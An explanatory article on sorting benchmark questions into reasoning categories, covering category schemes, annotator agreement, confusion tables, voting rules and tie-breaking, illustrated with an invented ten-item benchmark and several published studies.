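# Sorting benchmark questions by the reasoning they require: annotator voting, agreement and category scores

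## What reasoning categories are and why benchmarks report scores by category

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to compare their results. The usual score is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Many designers also sort the questions by the kind of reasoning each one needs (causal, spatial, numerical and so on) and publish a model's accuracy on each group to show what the model does well and badly. People called annotators usually do the sorting by reading each question and choosing a category for it, though some designers now use a language model instead.

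An *item* is one benchmark question or task, scored separately. Its *required skill* is the kind of reasoning it needs, and its *category label* is the skill name that annotators attach to it. A *category score* is a model's accuracy on all the items with one label. A model's *capability profile* is its full set of category scores, read as strengths and weaknesses.

### Ten questions and two models

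The invented benchmark below is small enough to check by hand.

| | Item | Category label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two plants get the same water, one on a windowsill and one in a cupboard. The cupboard plant turns pale. Why? | causal | right | right |
| 2 | A road is wet, but the cars parked on it are dry. Which is the likelier cause, rain or a street-cleaning truck? | causal | right | wrong |
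| 3 | Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in July. Would a ban on ice cream reduce drownings? | causal | right | right |
| 4 | A tank leaks 2 litres an hour. At noon it holds 30 litres and someone seals the leak. How much would it have held at 3 p.m. if nobody had? | causal | right | wrong |
| 5 | Ana faces north and makes two quarter turns to the right. Which way does she face? | spatial | wrong | right |
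| 6 | A cup stands left of a plate and a fork lies right of the plate. What is between the cup and the fork? | spatial | right | right |
| 7 | Someone paints a cube red and cuts it into 27 equal cubes. How many have no red face? | spatial | wrong | right |
| 8 | Three pens cost 2 dollars. What do 12 pens cost? | numerical | right | right |
| 9 | A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the trip? | numerical | right | wrong |
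| 10 | Which is larger, 3/8 or 0.4? | numerical | wrong | right |

Both models get seven of the ten items right, so a leaderboard would show them tied at 70%. By category, Model A scores 100% on causal items, 33% on spatial items and 67% on numerical items, while Model B scores 50% on causal, 100% on spatial and 67% on numerical. Someone who needs a model to read floor plans would pick B for its spatial score, which the total doesn't show.

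An item's category describes the skill needed to solve it, regardless of how a particular solver reaches the answer. Item 7 is an old puzzle, and a model may well recall the answer without reasoning about cubes. Annotators would still label it spatial, because solving it without having seen it before requires spatial reasoning. This difference between the skill an item requires and what a solver did causes considerable trouble later on.

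Real models with similar overall scores can also differ widely on particular skills. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) covers three models whose overall accuracies over 12 benchmarks differed by 0.4%. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Sending each question to the model strongest on the relevant skills raised accuracy by 3%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models of late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra, were level overall (76.6% and 76.4%) but almost 15 points apart on reasoning and language, although the error bars on the second comparison overlapped.

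Researchers like scores by category because an average can hide a weakness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems on ten faculties, including perception, memory and reasoning, and placing each result within the range of human scores. They argue that a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work, however good the rest of its "cognitive profile" is.

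School examiners reported scores by category before AI benchmarks did, and they call them *subscores*. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) gives the example of a made-up trainee teacher who gets 29 points out of 30 in language arts, 12 in mathematics, and 17 each in social studies and science. Most people who see such a report trust it as a guide to her strengths and weaknesses, and expect her to study mathematics. People read an AI model's category scores in much the same way.

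### Subject, format and reasoning

A label can describe a question's subject, its format, or the reasoning it requires, and published category lists often mix these up. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions. One question is which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it, with the choices luster, mass, weight and hardness. The subject is earth science and the format is multiple choice. The paper classifies the reasoning as "multihop", which roughly means joining several facts, in this case that luster is the way a surface reflects light and that people see reflected light. Removing the choices would change the format, and asking about fabrics would change the subject, but a student would still have to join the facts.

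In *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of question-answering datasets, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) warn against confusing a question's format with the reasoning it requires. Their example is "extractive" question answering, where the answer must be copied from a given passage. Researchers often discuss it as one problem, although datasets in that format can pose very different ones.

Benchmark categories still mix kinds of reasoning with subjects and input formats. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) sorts 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used into seven "reasoning types". One of these, commonsense and logical reasoning, is a kind of reasoning, but programming is closer to a subject, and "multimodal reasoning" mainly indicates that the input includes something other than text. A low score in multimodal reasoning could come from poor reasoning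 or from errors in perceiving the input.

The questions on a test can be labeled in more than one way. Sinharay and colleagues mention a test for teachers that other researchers divided by content into seven subscores, such as science and fine arts, and by skill into ten, such as solving classroom management problems. Neither division is wrong, because the two sets of subscores measure different things about the teacher.

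Reasoning labels are harder to assign than subject or format labels. Annotators can usually identify a question's subject and format by reading it, and they seldom disagree about whether it has four answer options. To label the reasoning, they have to judge what solving the question requires. Even the line between knowledge and reasoning is blurry. Clark and colleagues listed the kinds of knowledge and the kinds of reasoning in ARC separately, but "algebraic" and "spatial / kinematic" appear on both lists.

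### From a category score to a claim about ability

Suppose that on some larger benchmark a model gets 70% of the items labelled causal right and 90% of everything else. Most readers will conclude that the model is weak at causal reasoning. That conclusion goes further than the score, because it is also about causal questions the model hasn't been asked, and the 70% measures only its performance on those particular items.

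Test theorists discuss this step under the name of *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The issue is sharpest for abstract abilities such as reasoning, which nobody can inspect directly. On one account in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), validity is a feature of how people interpret a score and not of the test, so researchers have to spell out the inference they want to draw and what it rests on. For the step from "70% on items labelled causal" to "weak at causal reasoning", the assumptions are these:

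1. The labels are right. Items labelled causal do need causal reasoning.
2. Each item needs that skill and little else, so a wrong answer points to the skill.
3. The category has enough items that luck mostly cancels out.
4. The categories are comparable in difficulty, so a gap between two scores comes from the model and not from the questions.

Even in the ten-item benchmark, a question can fit more than one category. Item 4, the leaking tank, requires a solver to imagine that nobody sealed the leak and then to subtract 6 from 30. Model B got this item wrong, along with item 9, which is plain clock arithmetic, so the subtraction may have been the problem. If the annotators had labelled item 4 numerical instead of causal, Model B's causal score would be 67% instead of 50%, and its numerical score would be 50% instead of 67%. Its weakest category would then be numerical instead of causal,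 even though its answers would be the same.

Some benchmark designers mix skills on purpose. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, present 820 problems that each require several kinds of reasoning. When they estimated models' abilities separately for each category, the estimates mostly stayed close to the overall one. They interpret a category score on such items as "a differential lens on a shared ability" rather than a measure of a separate sub-skill. That seems right for their benchmark, and it probably also applies to many others whose designers did not intend to mix skills.

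Category labels may not refer to distinct abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities and the benchmarks measured them well, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark. Often they did not. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept. One accuracy measure meant to capture social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

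This result is partly expected, because the open models in the sample range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones at nearly everything, which raises all the correlations. Desai and colleagues also compared whole benchmarks, not categories within one benchmark. Still, a category label alone is not evidence that the category measures a separate ability.

A category score is imprecise when the category has few items. With four causal items, each answer moves the score by 25 percentage points. Even with ten items, a model that answers seven correctly could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%, based on a 95% Wilson interval.

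Sinharay and colleagues describe a stricter test from educational measurement. A subscore adds something only if it predicts an examinee's true level in that category, with luck removed, better than the total score does. On one form of the teachers' test above, with 30 items in every category, only mathematics passed, and the total was the better predictor for the other three subjects. An earlier survey by Sinharay found that no subscore passed in 16 of 25 tests in actual use. Subscores fail partly because categories are short and partly because people who do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, so the total already contains most of the information. These figures come from human examinees and should not be applied directly to AI models, but 30 items is more than many benchmark categories have.

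When some categories are harder than others, a model's scores can look uneven even if its abilities are not. The trainee teacher scored 17 out of 30 in science and 29 in language arts, but the average examinee scored 17.2 and 25.0, so she is about average in science. Her weak subject is mathematics, where she scored 12 against an average of 19.4. Categories in AI benchmarks also differ in difficulty. When five people answered a sample of questions from *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark about understanding people in videos, they got 92% right in one capability category and 79% in another. A model with the same two scores would match the human pattern, yet it would appear to have a 13-point weakness in the second category. *SkillEval* (2026) similarly warns that the mix of easy and hard items can bias plain averages.

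This last assumption matters only for comparisons between categories. Models A and B were tested on the same three spatial items, so B's lead on them does not depend on how hard spatial items are in general. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking a system against people who did the same tasks, which puts every faculty on a common scale.

### Where the labels come from

Reasoning labels began as a way to describe a dataset. ARC contains 7,787 science questions written for school tests. Clark and colleagues put 2,590 of them in a harder Challenge Set because two simple programs both got them wrong. One program searched a large body of text for the answer, and the other relied on which words tend to occur together. To show what kinds of reasoning the Challenge Set requires, Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 of its questions into nine types: question logic, linguistic matching,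 multihop reasoning, comparison, algebraic, hypothetical or counterfactual, explanation or meta-reasoning, spatial or kinematic, and analogy. They also charted how common each type was.

Clark and colleagues did not define any of the types, and gave only one example question for each. The example for "spatial / kinematic" asks where a sidewalk will feel hottest on a clear day, and the answer is in direct sunlight. A reader could just as well see that as a question about causes, and one example is not enough to tell how to classify the next such question. They called the sizes of the categories "necessarily approximate", because somebody had to judge subjectively what the main challenge in each question was, and offered the result as a "rough atlas". The sample was also small, so a type that makes up 10% of the Challenge Set could easily appear anywhere from 4 to 16 times in 100 questions.

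Analysing a small sample of questions is enough for a rough overview of a dataset, and it was normal practice. Rogers and colleagues found that nearly every paper introducing a question-answering dataset includes some analysis of this kind, but the categories vary too much to compare datasets. The samples are small largely because careful labelling takes expert time. A common shortcut is to sort questions by their first word, such as "what" or "where", which gives some information about the answer but very little about how to reach it.

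Category labels need to be more reliable when they are used to score models, because a mistake then changes what people believe about a model instead of just making a slice of a descriptive chart slightly too big. Later in 2018, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues returned to ARC with written definitions and at least three annotators per question in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which is built from primary-school picture problems, takes the same approach. It labels every question by task and by the visual skill required, and keeps a skill tag only where a majority of annotators agreed. However, many benchmarks, including the widely used WinoGrande and BIG-bench, lack fine-grained labels for the skills their questions test, according to *BenchBrowser* (2026).

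A designer who wants reasonably reliable category scores starts by defining the categories clearly enough for strangers to apply them. Several annotators then label each item, and the designer needs a rule for combining their votes and a measure of how far they agree. Because annotators can share a mistake, the designer also needs a separate check that the items require the skill on the label. The scores are worth computing only after these steps, and if the categories differ in size, the designer has to decide how much each should count. Items that need two skills at once, like the leaking tank, cause difficulty at every step. They have led some designers to replace the single label with a list of skills for each item, or with ratings of how much of each ability it demands.

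## Writing the category scheme

Before annotators vote, the designer has to decide where the categories come from, how many there should be, whether an item can have more than one, and how to word the definitions. A pilot on a small sample then shows which decisions were mistakes.

### Where the categories come from

Some designers take their categories from theory. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of photos and video clips with questions that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Three of its four domains come from cognitive science, where researchers separately study how people understand objects and space, intuitive physics, and other minds. Guo and colleagues added a fourth domain for abstract patterns and divided the four into eleven subdomains.

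A category scheme based on theory can include kinds of question that nobody has written yet. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) starts from a psychological model in which readers decode the words, connect neighbouring statements, and build a picture of the whole situation. If a story describes a princess climbing out of a tower while her mother sleeps, asking who climbed out tests little more than decoding, but asking what would have happened if the mother had been awake tests the reader's picture of the situation. Sugawara and colleagues concluded that most reading benchmarks tested this kind of understanding poorly, a gap they could hardly have noticed by sorting the existing questions.

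Categories taken from a theory don't always separate real questions. Sugawara and colleagues place causal, temporal, spatial, logical and mathematical reasoning on the same level, that of connecting statements, but most benchmark designers would want to separate them. The scheme in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is finer, but two of its subdomains overlap. One covers the space that a person or object can reach, and the other covers what someone standing elsewhere could see or reach. A question about whether a child across the table could reach a cup seems to fit both. In that project, the writer picks a subdomain before composing the question. Reviewers then drop questions that are ambiguous or whose answer people dispute, but a question can pass those checks and still fit two subdomains.

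A designer who already has the questions can derive the categories from them, as Clark and colleagues did for ARC. Boratko and colleagues kept nine types, renamed some, and wrote an instruction for each:

| Label | When to apply it | Example from ARC, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Question logic | The question makes no sense without its answer options | Which item is not made from a material grown in nature? |
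| Linguistic matching | The solver must align the question with a retrieved sentence or fact | Which of these best describes a mineral? |
| Causal / explanation | One retrieved fact is enough to work out the answer | Why can steam be used to cook food? |
| Multihop reasoning | The answer takes two or more separate facts | Which property of a mineral can you determine by looking? |
| Hypothetical / counterfactual | The solver must apply abstract facts to a described scenario | If the Sun were larger, what else would have to be true for life on Earth? |
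| Comparison | The solver must compare things along some dimension | What does a red star have more of than the Sun? |
| Algebraic | The answer takes any numerical calculation | What is the resistance of a 72-watt unit on a 24-volt supply? |
| Physical model | The question turns on a physical or spatial relationship | Where will a sidewalk feel hottest? |
| Analogy | The question directly states an analogy | Which body system works like messenger molecules in a cell? |

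A scheme derived from one test may not suit another. Sugawara and colleagues object that the ARC categories are limited to elementary science. The "question logic" category would also contain no questions on any benchmark without answer options.

Kelly and colleagues started *Humanity's First Exam* from model failures. They collected widely shared social-media posts in which new models had made elementary mistakes, and sorted them into five broad areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. They then assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. The five areas were too coarse, because a single prompt often mixed several skills, so they annotated the pilot prompts in more detail, clustered them, and arrived at 23 narrower sub-abilities.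 They then wrote 321 new prompts rather than fitting the old ones into the new categories. Each new prompt was meant to target a single sub-ability, so that a failure would point to a specific weakness.

The narrower categories separated skills on which models perform very differently. The final scheme split the old area "Basic arithmetic and counting", putting calculation in a mathematical group and counting objects in a picture in a visual one. The 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested averaged 98% on the original prompts in the mathematical group, while object counting was among their worst categories. A single score for the old area would have hidden this difference.

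Writing a prompt that needs only one skill is hard. One of the published examples shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Kelly and colleagues file it under colour identification, but a solver also has to read the sign and find the third letter, so a wrong answer could come from any of those steps. Prompts this narrow also differ from ordinary work, which combines skills, and success on each skill alone doesn't guarantee success on the combination.

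Kelly and colleagues also lost three whole categories when they filtered their prompts: analogical reasoning, inductive and probabilistic reasoning, and temporal arithmetic. They kept a prompt only if at least three of four people could solve it and it passed an audit for ambiguity and wrong answers. These two checks eliminated 179 of 315 groups of related prompts. As a result, *Humanity's First Exam* has no score for temporal arithmetic, which item 9 in the ten-item benchmark above (the length of a train journey) requires and Model B may lack. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, makes the general point that designers choose which categories to try to cover, but the admission checks determine what the benchmark contains. Designers should therefore publish the list again after filtering, with the empty categories marked, as Kelly and colleagues did.

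Starting from failures also leaves out whatever people don't post about. Kelly and colleagues required every prompt to have "shock value", meaning that a model's failure on it looks absurd, and subtler weaknesses are unlikely to qualify. None of the 23 sub-abilities covers working out what another person believes or intends; the closest is grasping the implied meaning of a statement. Yet social understanding was the lowest-scoring domain for 21 of the 25 models that Guo and colleagues tested. Known failures are a good source of categories, but checking them against a theory would probably have exposed this gap.

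### How many categories

More categories allow a more specific diagnosis, but they leave fewer items in each and give annotators more boundaries to judge. Nine categories make 36 pairs that an annotator could confuse, and 23 make 253. Most of those pairs, such as object counting and sarcasm, are easy to tell apart, but finer schemes still tend to lower agreement. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026) reports only 28.6% agreement between annotators on fine-grained categories, even when matches on the broader parent category are counted.

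A common compromise is to have two levels of categories. *HumanSightBench* has 21 subcategories in seven groups, and Kelly and colleagues put their sub-abilities into four. Annotators choose the narrow label, and the designer can report scores for the broad groups if the narrow categories prove too small or too unreliable. This works well when the categories that annotators are likely to confuse are in the same group. *Humanity's First Exam* has categories called "spatial and topological reasoning" and "spatial reasoning", but both belong to the same broad group, so confusing them would not affect the group's score.

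It is reasonable to keep a category only if somebody would respond differently to a low score in it than to a low score in another category. If a developer would respond the same way to low scores in "retrodiction" (inferring what has already happened) and "extrapolation" (predicting what comes next), annotators don't need to distinguish them.

### One label or several

With one label per item, every item counts once and the category scores are easy to read. But when an item needs two skills, as the leaking tank question in item 4 does, annotators have to leave one out.

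Rogers and colleagues argue that part of this problem comes from putting different kinds of description on one list. They propose describing each question along several separate dimensions: the type of inference, where the information comes from, how the solver has to interpret the input, what the solver has to model about the world, and how many steps the answer takes. "Multi-step" and "causal" are then on different dimensions, so they no longer compete. The nine ARC labels do compete, because they are on one list and a question can easily fit several of them. For example, "multihop" refers to the number of facts, "algebraic" to an operation and "question logic" largely to format, and all three can apply to the same question.

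*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) separates dimensions to a limited extent. Its annotators choose exactly one of 12 categories, then answer separately whether the question requires reasoning beyond recall and whether that reasoning takes several steps. In *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, each problem has one task-type label but can have several skill tags, because a shape may both rotate and change shading.

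Boratko and colleagues kept a single list but let annotators choose several labels and rank them by importance. An annotator could label the leaking tank "hypothetical, algebraic", and the designer could still use the first label for simple category scores. However, annotators then have to agree on the order as well as the labels. Rogers and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably tell which of several linguistic skills is most "central" to a question, and the same doubt applies to reasoning skills. If the designer doesn't need the order, an unordered set of labels is safer. Scoring items with several labels raises other complications, which are discussed later.

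### Wording the definitions

Boratko and colleagues wrote their instructions so that new annotators could tell the classes apart without first studying the dataset. The most useful instructions contain a test that an annotator can carry out. For question logic, the annotator considers whether anyone could answer the question without its answer options. For "causal / explanation" and "multihop", the annotator imagines explaining the answer to a ten-year-old and counts the facts needed, which is one for causal and at least two for multihop.

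Annotators also had to name the reasoning that "a competent student with access to Wikipedia" would need. Without this instruction, they would tend to describe how they reached the answer themselves, and a physicist who remembers why steam cooks food would see no reasoning in that question. Similarly, annotators following the Islamic question-answering guidelines rate how hard a question would be for a competent respondent with Islamic knowledge, regardless of what they know themselves.

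Specifying what the solver can look up matters because the available facts can change the label. Boratko and colleagues use the example of a question about how giant redwoods change energy from one form to another. A student who finds the sentence "trees change solar energy into chemical energy" only has to match it to the right option, so the label is linguistic matching. A student who finds only that *plants* do this also needs the fact that trees are plants, so the question becomes multihop. To give annotators common ground, the labelling program displayed search results from a collection of science texts. But annotators could also type their own searches, so two of them might still see different sentences and each correctly choose a different label.

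A third device, the precedence rule, lists any other label that applies to a question before "linguistic matching" and "multihop", so a question that requires a formula and some matching is "algebraic, linguistic". Boratko and colleagues wanted a clean split into as many distinct categories as possible. But almost every science question involves matching words to facts or joining several facts, and they noticed that they could trivially put many questions in one of these two categories. Without the rule, the two would have covered much of the dataset.

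The rule changes what the two categories mean. If a designer scores models by first label, "multihop" contains only the questions that require several facts and fit none of the seven other labels, apart from linguistic matching. A model could do badly on these questions and still be good at joining facts in algebra problems. Anyone who publishes such a score should state this restriction next to it.

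The precedence rule doesn't rank the other seven labels, and their definitions overlap. "Causal / explanation" includes questions about the most likely result of an event, while "hypothetical" includes questions about what happens when lemon juice is added to water. Asking for the hottest part of a sidewalk is the official example of "physical model", but it should also qualify as "comparison", which includes asking for the brightest star. The leaking tank question meets the definitions of both "hypothetical" and "algebraic". The instructions mostly describe what belongs in a category and rarely what doesn't, which is probably one reason the annotators still disagreed widely about the reasoning labels.

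### Piloting the scheme

Designers can find most overlaps of this kind before the main labelling begins. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) describes a procedure for classifying bugs that also applies to reasoning skills. Three coders each read 100 failed programs, chosen to cover different models and types of failure, and described what had gone wrong in their own words. They then compared their descriptions, merged labels that meant the same thing, split labels that covered two mechanisms, and dropped labels too rare or too vague to apply consistently. Each remaining label got a definition, inclusion and exclusion criteria, and examples. In further rounds, the coders traced their disagreements to overlapping labels, overly abstract definitions and missing decision rules. They froze the scheme before labelling the main sample of 384 failures, because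 revising it midway would have made the agreement figures hard to interpret.

A *confusion table* shows where annotators disagree. In the invented example below, two annotators independently label the same 100 pilot items under a draft scheme with five categories. Each row is the first annotator's choice and each column is the second's, so the bold diagonal counts the items on which they agree.

| Annotator 1 ↓ / Annotator 2 → | Causal | Hypothetical | Spatial | Numerical | Commonsense |
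|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | **14** | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Hypothetical | 7 | **6** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spatial | 0 | 0 | **15** | 1 | 3 |
| Numerical | 1 | 0 | 7 | **16** | 2 |
| Commonsense | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | **5** |

The annotators agree on 56 items and disagree on 44. Of the disagreements, 41 involve the causal and hypothetical categories, the spatial and numerical categories, or the commonsense category. Each of these three groups needs a different fix.

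*Merging causal and hypothetical.* The annotators disagreed on whether 15 items were causal or hypothetical, in roughly equal numbers each way, and agreed on only six hypothetical items. If the disputed items resemble the question of whether an ice cream ban would reduce drownings, which involves both a cause and an imagined change, no rewording will make them fit only one category. The designer could add a precedence rule, but merging the categories is simpler if nobody needs separate scores.

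The annotators split between spatial and numerical on eight items. In seven of the eight, Annotator 1 chose numerical and Annotator 2 chose spatial, which suggests that each is consistently following a different rule. The disputed items might be like the painted cube in item 7, where the answer is a number but the difficulty is in picturing the small cubes. The designer can add a sentence to the definitions saying that an item is spatial if the solver has to picture an arrangement before calculating.

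One possible revision is to split the commonsense category. Annotators used this label in 18 disagreements, spread over all four other categories, and agreed on it only five times. That pattern usually means that a category mixes different kinds of question. The designer might read the 23 items and find that some are about people's intentions and the rest are causal or spatial questions about everyday objects. The first group could become a new "social" category, and the rest could move to the existing categories that fit them.

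The designer has to read the disputed items, because the table alone can't show which fix is right. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a scheme for labelling the steps in a model's written reasoning, annotators most often disagreed about whether a step was "reasoning" or something else. For example, when a step proposed using the midpoint formula to find a point's coordinates, one annotator called it reasoning and another called it planning. The annotators discussed such cases and revised the guidelines and definitions accordingly.

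Merging causal and hypothetical in the table raises agreement from 56 to 71 items, although no annotator has changed their mind. A scheme with a single category would reach 100. Automated pilots also need to account for this effect. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes a pilot in which four language models label records of AI agents at work and a program tracks the pairs of categories they confuse. If agreement is below a target, the program proposes merging, adding or relabelling categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. This process is fast, but merging is the easiest way to reach the target, so a person should check that the remaining categories are still worth scoring.

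Annotators need the option to choose none of the labels, because a confusion table also can't show that a category is missing from the scheme. In *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025), labellers marked anything that didn't fit as "Pending", and reviewing those cases led them to add a subcategory for syntax errors.

A small pilot gives little evidence about rare categories. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) provided definitions and boundary examples for 33 types of symptom and 27 types of cause, then piloted them on 50 bug reports, fewer than two per category on average. It reported agreement above 0.92, but a high overall figure can hide confusion in categories that rarely occur. A designer can pick more pilot items from the categories that look rare or easy to confuse. The revised definitions then need a second sample that the annotators haven't seen,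 since they will remember how they settled the old items.

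## Collecting labels from several annotators and combining their votes

Once the categories are written, several people label each item and the designer combines their choices. Using one annotator would be cheaper, but nobody could tell a sound judgement from a slip or a personal habit, such as calling every question with a number in it numerical. Combining several labels removes much of this individual error, but not mistakes that most of the annotators make.

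### Setting up the annotation

Annotators have to understand both the questions and the category definitions. For *The Quantitative Reasoning for College Science (QuaRCS) Assessment, 1*, Follette, McCarthy and colleagues (2015) asked 15 numeracy and mathematics educators which skills each question on their test for college students assesses. Two education experts and one non-expert marked the school picture problems in *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*. Annotators for *LSR-Ben* (2026) had to find the first faulty step in a written chain of reasoning and name the type of error. All of them had to pass a competency test, and those who worked on science items had a degree in the subject. Expertise reduces careless errors, but people with the same training may misread a question in the same way, so a mixed group has some advantage.

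Studies commonly have three annotators label each item, not necessarily the same three each time. For *RECON* (2026), a test of AI memory over long texts, a pool of 23 people supplied three annotations for each of 200 sampled questions. Boratko and colleagues collected labels from at least three of their ten annotators for each of 192 ARC questions.

Two annotators are often enough, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. The designer can ask a third person only when the first two disagree and still get the same majority labels as with three votes on every item. With two categories and annotators who are each right 70% of the time, the first two agree on 58% of items, so the average number of votes per item falls from 3 to 2.42. The third annotator shouldn't know that the item is in dispute. When the first two agree, the designer has no record of whether a third person would have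 dissented, which matters for measuring agreement.

Annotators should label without seeing or discussing one another's choices. If one person persuades two colleagues, their three matching votes contain little more information than one. Seeing related questions can also influence a vote. Five annotators reviewed each question in *MotiveBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about people's motives. Each annotator saw only one question per scenario, so that related questions couldn't reveal the answer.

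Boratko and colleagues showed each annotator the questions in random order. Over a long session, people tire and their idea of a category drifts. If everyone labels the questions in the same order, they are all tired when they reach the last ones, and their errors on those questions are more likely to coincide.

Whether to show annotators the correct answer is a harder choice. Annotators who misunderstand a question will probably mislabel it, but those who see the answer first may underrate the reasoning needed to reach it. Boratko and colleagues left the answer options unmarked and let annotators click on one to check whether it was correct. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models reason about other people's beliefs and feelings, had annotators answer each question before they saw any suggested reasons, and stored later revisions separately. A similar procedure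 would suit skill labels. Annotators would solve the item, label it, check the answer and then revise the label if necessary, and both versions would be kept.

Annotators also need a way to decline to label a question. Boratko and colleagues let them skip it. The markers for *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* could record "refuse" if they thought no answer was correct, and 34 questions were excluded because at least two markers refused or no answer had a majority. Chung and colleagues offered "multiple", "none" and "uncertain". Keeping these responses separate is useful for skill labels because the problems they suggest need different fixes. "Multiple" suggests that a question needs several skills, "none" that a category is missing, and "uncertain" that the annotator can't apply a definition.

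### How much voting helps

Suppose an item is either causal or numerical, and each annotator independently chooses the right label 70% of the time. The majority of three annotators is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, for a total of 78.4%. The majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, and the majority of fifteen 95.0%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now called the Condorcet jury theorem, in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

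The same arithmetic makes voting less reliable than a single annotator when most people get an item wrong. The words "how many" in item 7, the painted cube, may lead people to call it numerical even if the definitions make it spatial. If 60% of the pool from which the designer recruits reads it that way, and annotators work independently, the wrong label wins 60% of the time with one annotator, 64.8% with three, 68.3% with five and 78.7% with fifteen.

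An average accuracy of 70% doesn't tell the designer how much voting will help. Every item might have a 70% chance of getting the right label from any one annotator. Or 75 items in 100 might be fairly clear, with 80% of people right, while the other 25 mislead most people, with only 40% right. The average is 70% either way, but the results of voting differ a great deal:

| Annotators | Right labels if all items are alike | Right labels if 25 in 100 items mislead most people | Chance that a misreading shared by 60% wins |
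|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 68.3% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

Voting removes individual annotators' biases but amplifies the ones they share. In the mixed case, accuracy peaks at about 80%, and with a very large number of annotators it would fall back to 75%, because the vote would get the clear items right and the misleading ones wrong.

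Shared misreadings can come from an item's surface wording, a vague guideline that everyone naturally interprets the same way, or common training. Recruiting more people of the same kind doesn't help, but recruiting people with a different background or rewriting the definition might. A shared misreading can't be detected from the votes alone, because fifteen people who share it agree as closely as fifteen people who are right.

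Most schemes have more than two categories, so annotators who are wrong may choose different labels. The right label can then win with less than half the votes, but ties become common even with an odd number of annotators. Suppose there are five categories, and each annotator chooses the right one half the time and otherwise picks one of the four wrong ones at random. With three annotators, the right label gets at least two votes on 50% of items, a wrong label gets at least two on 17%, and all three annotators choose different labels on the remaining 33%. With five annotators, 22% of items still end in a tie for first place.

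### Thresholds and ties

A *plurality vote* gives an item the label that most annotators chose, even if fewer than half chose it. A *majority vote* requires more than half. The designer can also set a higher bar, up to unanimity. For the same five categories and five annotators, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Right label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 62% | 16% | 22% |
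| Majority (three of five) | 50% | 6% | 44% |
| Four of five | 19% | 0.4% | 81% |
| Unanimity | 3% | 0.01% | 97% |

Stricter rules leave fewer items with labels, but a larger share of those labels are right (79% under plurality, 89% under majority and 98% under four of five). Real annotators are usually more accurate than the ones assumed here, so fewer items go unlabelled in practice. Items that need two skills are the most likely to split the vote, so discarding unlabelled items under a strict rule mostly removes these questions. The category scores then overrepresent questions that fit clearly into one category.

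The next table applies several rules to invented votes by seven annotators on items from the ten-item benchmark. The scheme for these votes also has a hypothetical category.

| Item | Votes | Plurality | Majority | Six of seven | Unanimity | Every label with three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, pale plant | causal 7 | causal | causal | causal | causal | causal |
| 2, wet road | causal 6, spatial 1 | causal | causal | causal | none | causal |
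| 7, painted cube | spatial 4, numerical 3 | spatial | spatial | none | none | spatial, numerical |
| 3, ice cream ban | causal 3, hypothetical 2, numerical 2 | causal | none | none | none | causal |
| 4, leaking tank | causal 3, numerical 3, hypothetical 1 | tie | none | none | none | causal, numerical |

The tie on the leaking tank matters because Model B's weakest category depended on that one label. Choosing the first label in alphabetical order, as some software does by default, would put every such tie in the causal category. A random draw is fairer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and still had ties on up to 1.1% of items. Kohli settled them with a fixed formula that works like a coin toss but gives the same result each time someone repeats the analysis. Such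 a draw makes the label reproducible but not necessarily correct, so it is better to have a person review the ties if there are few.

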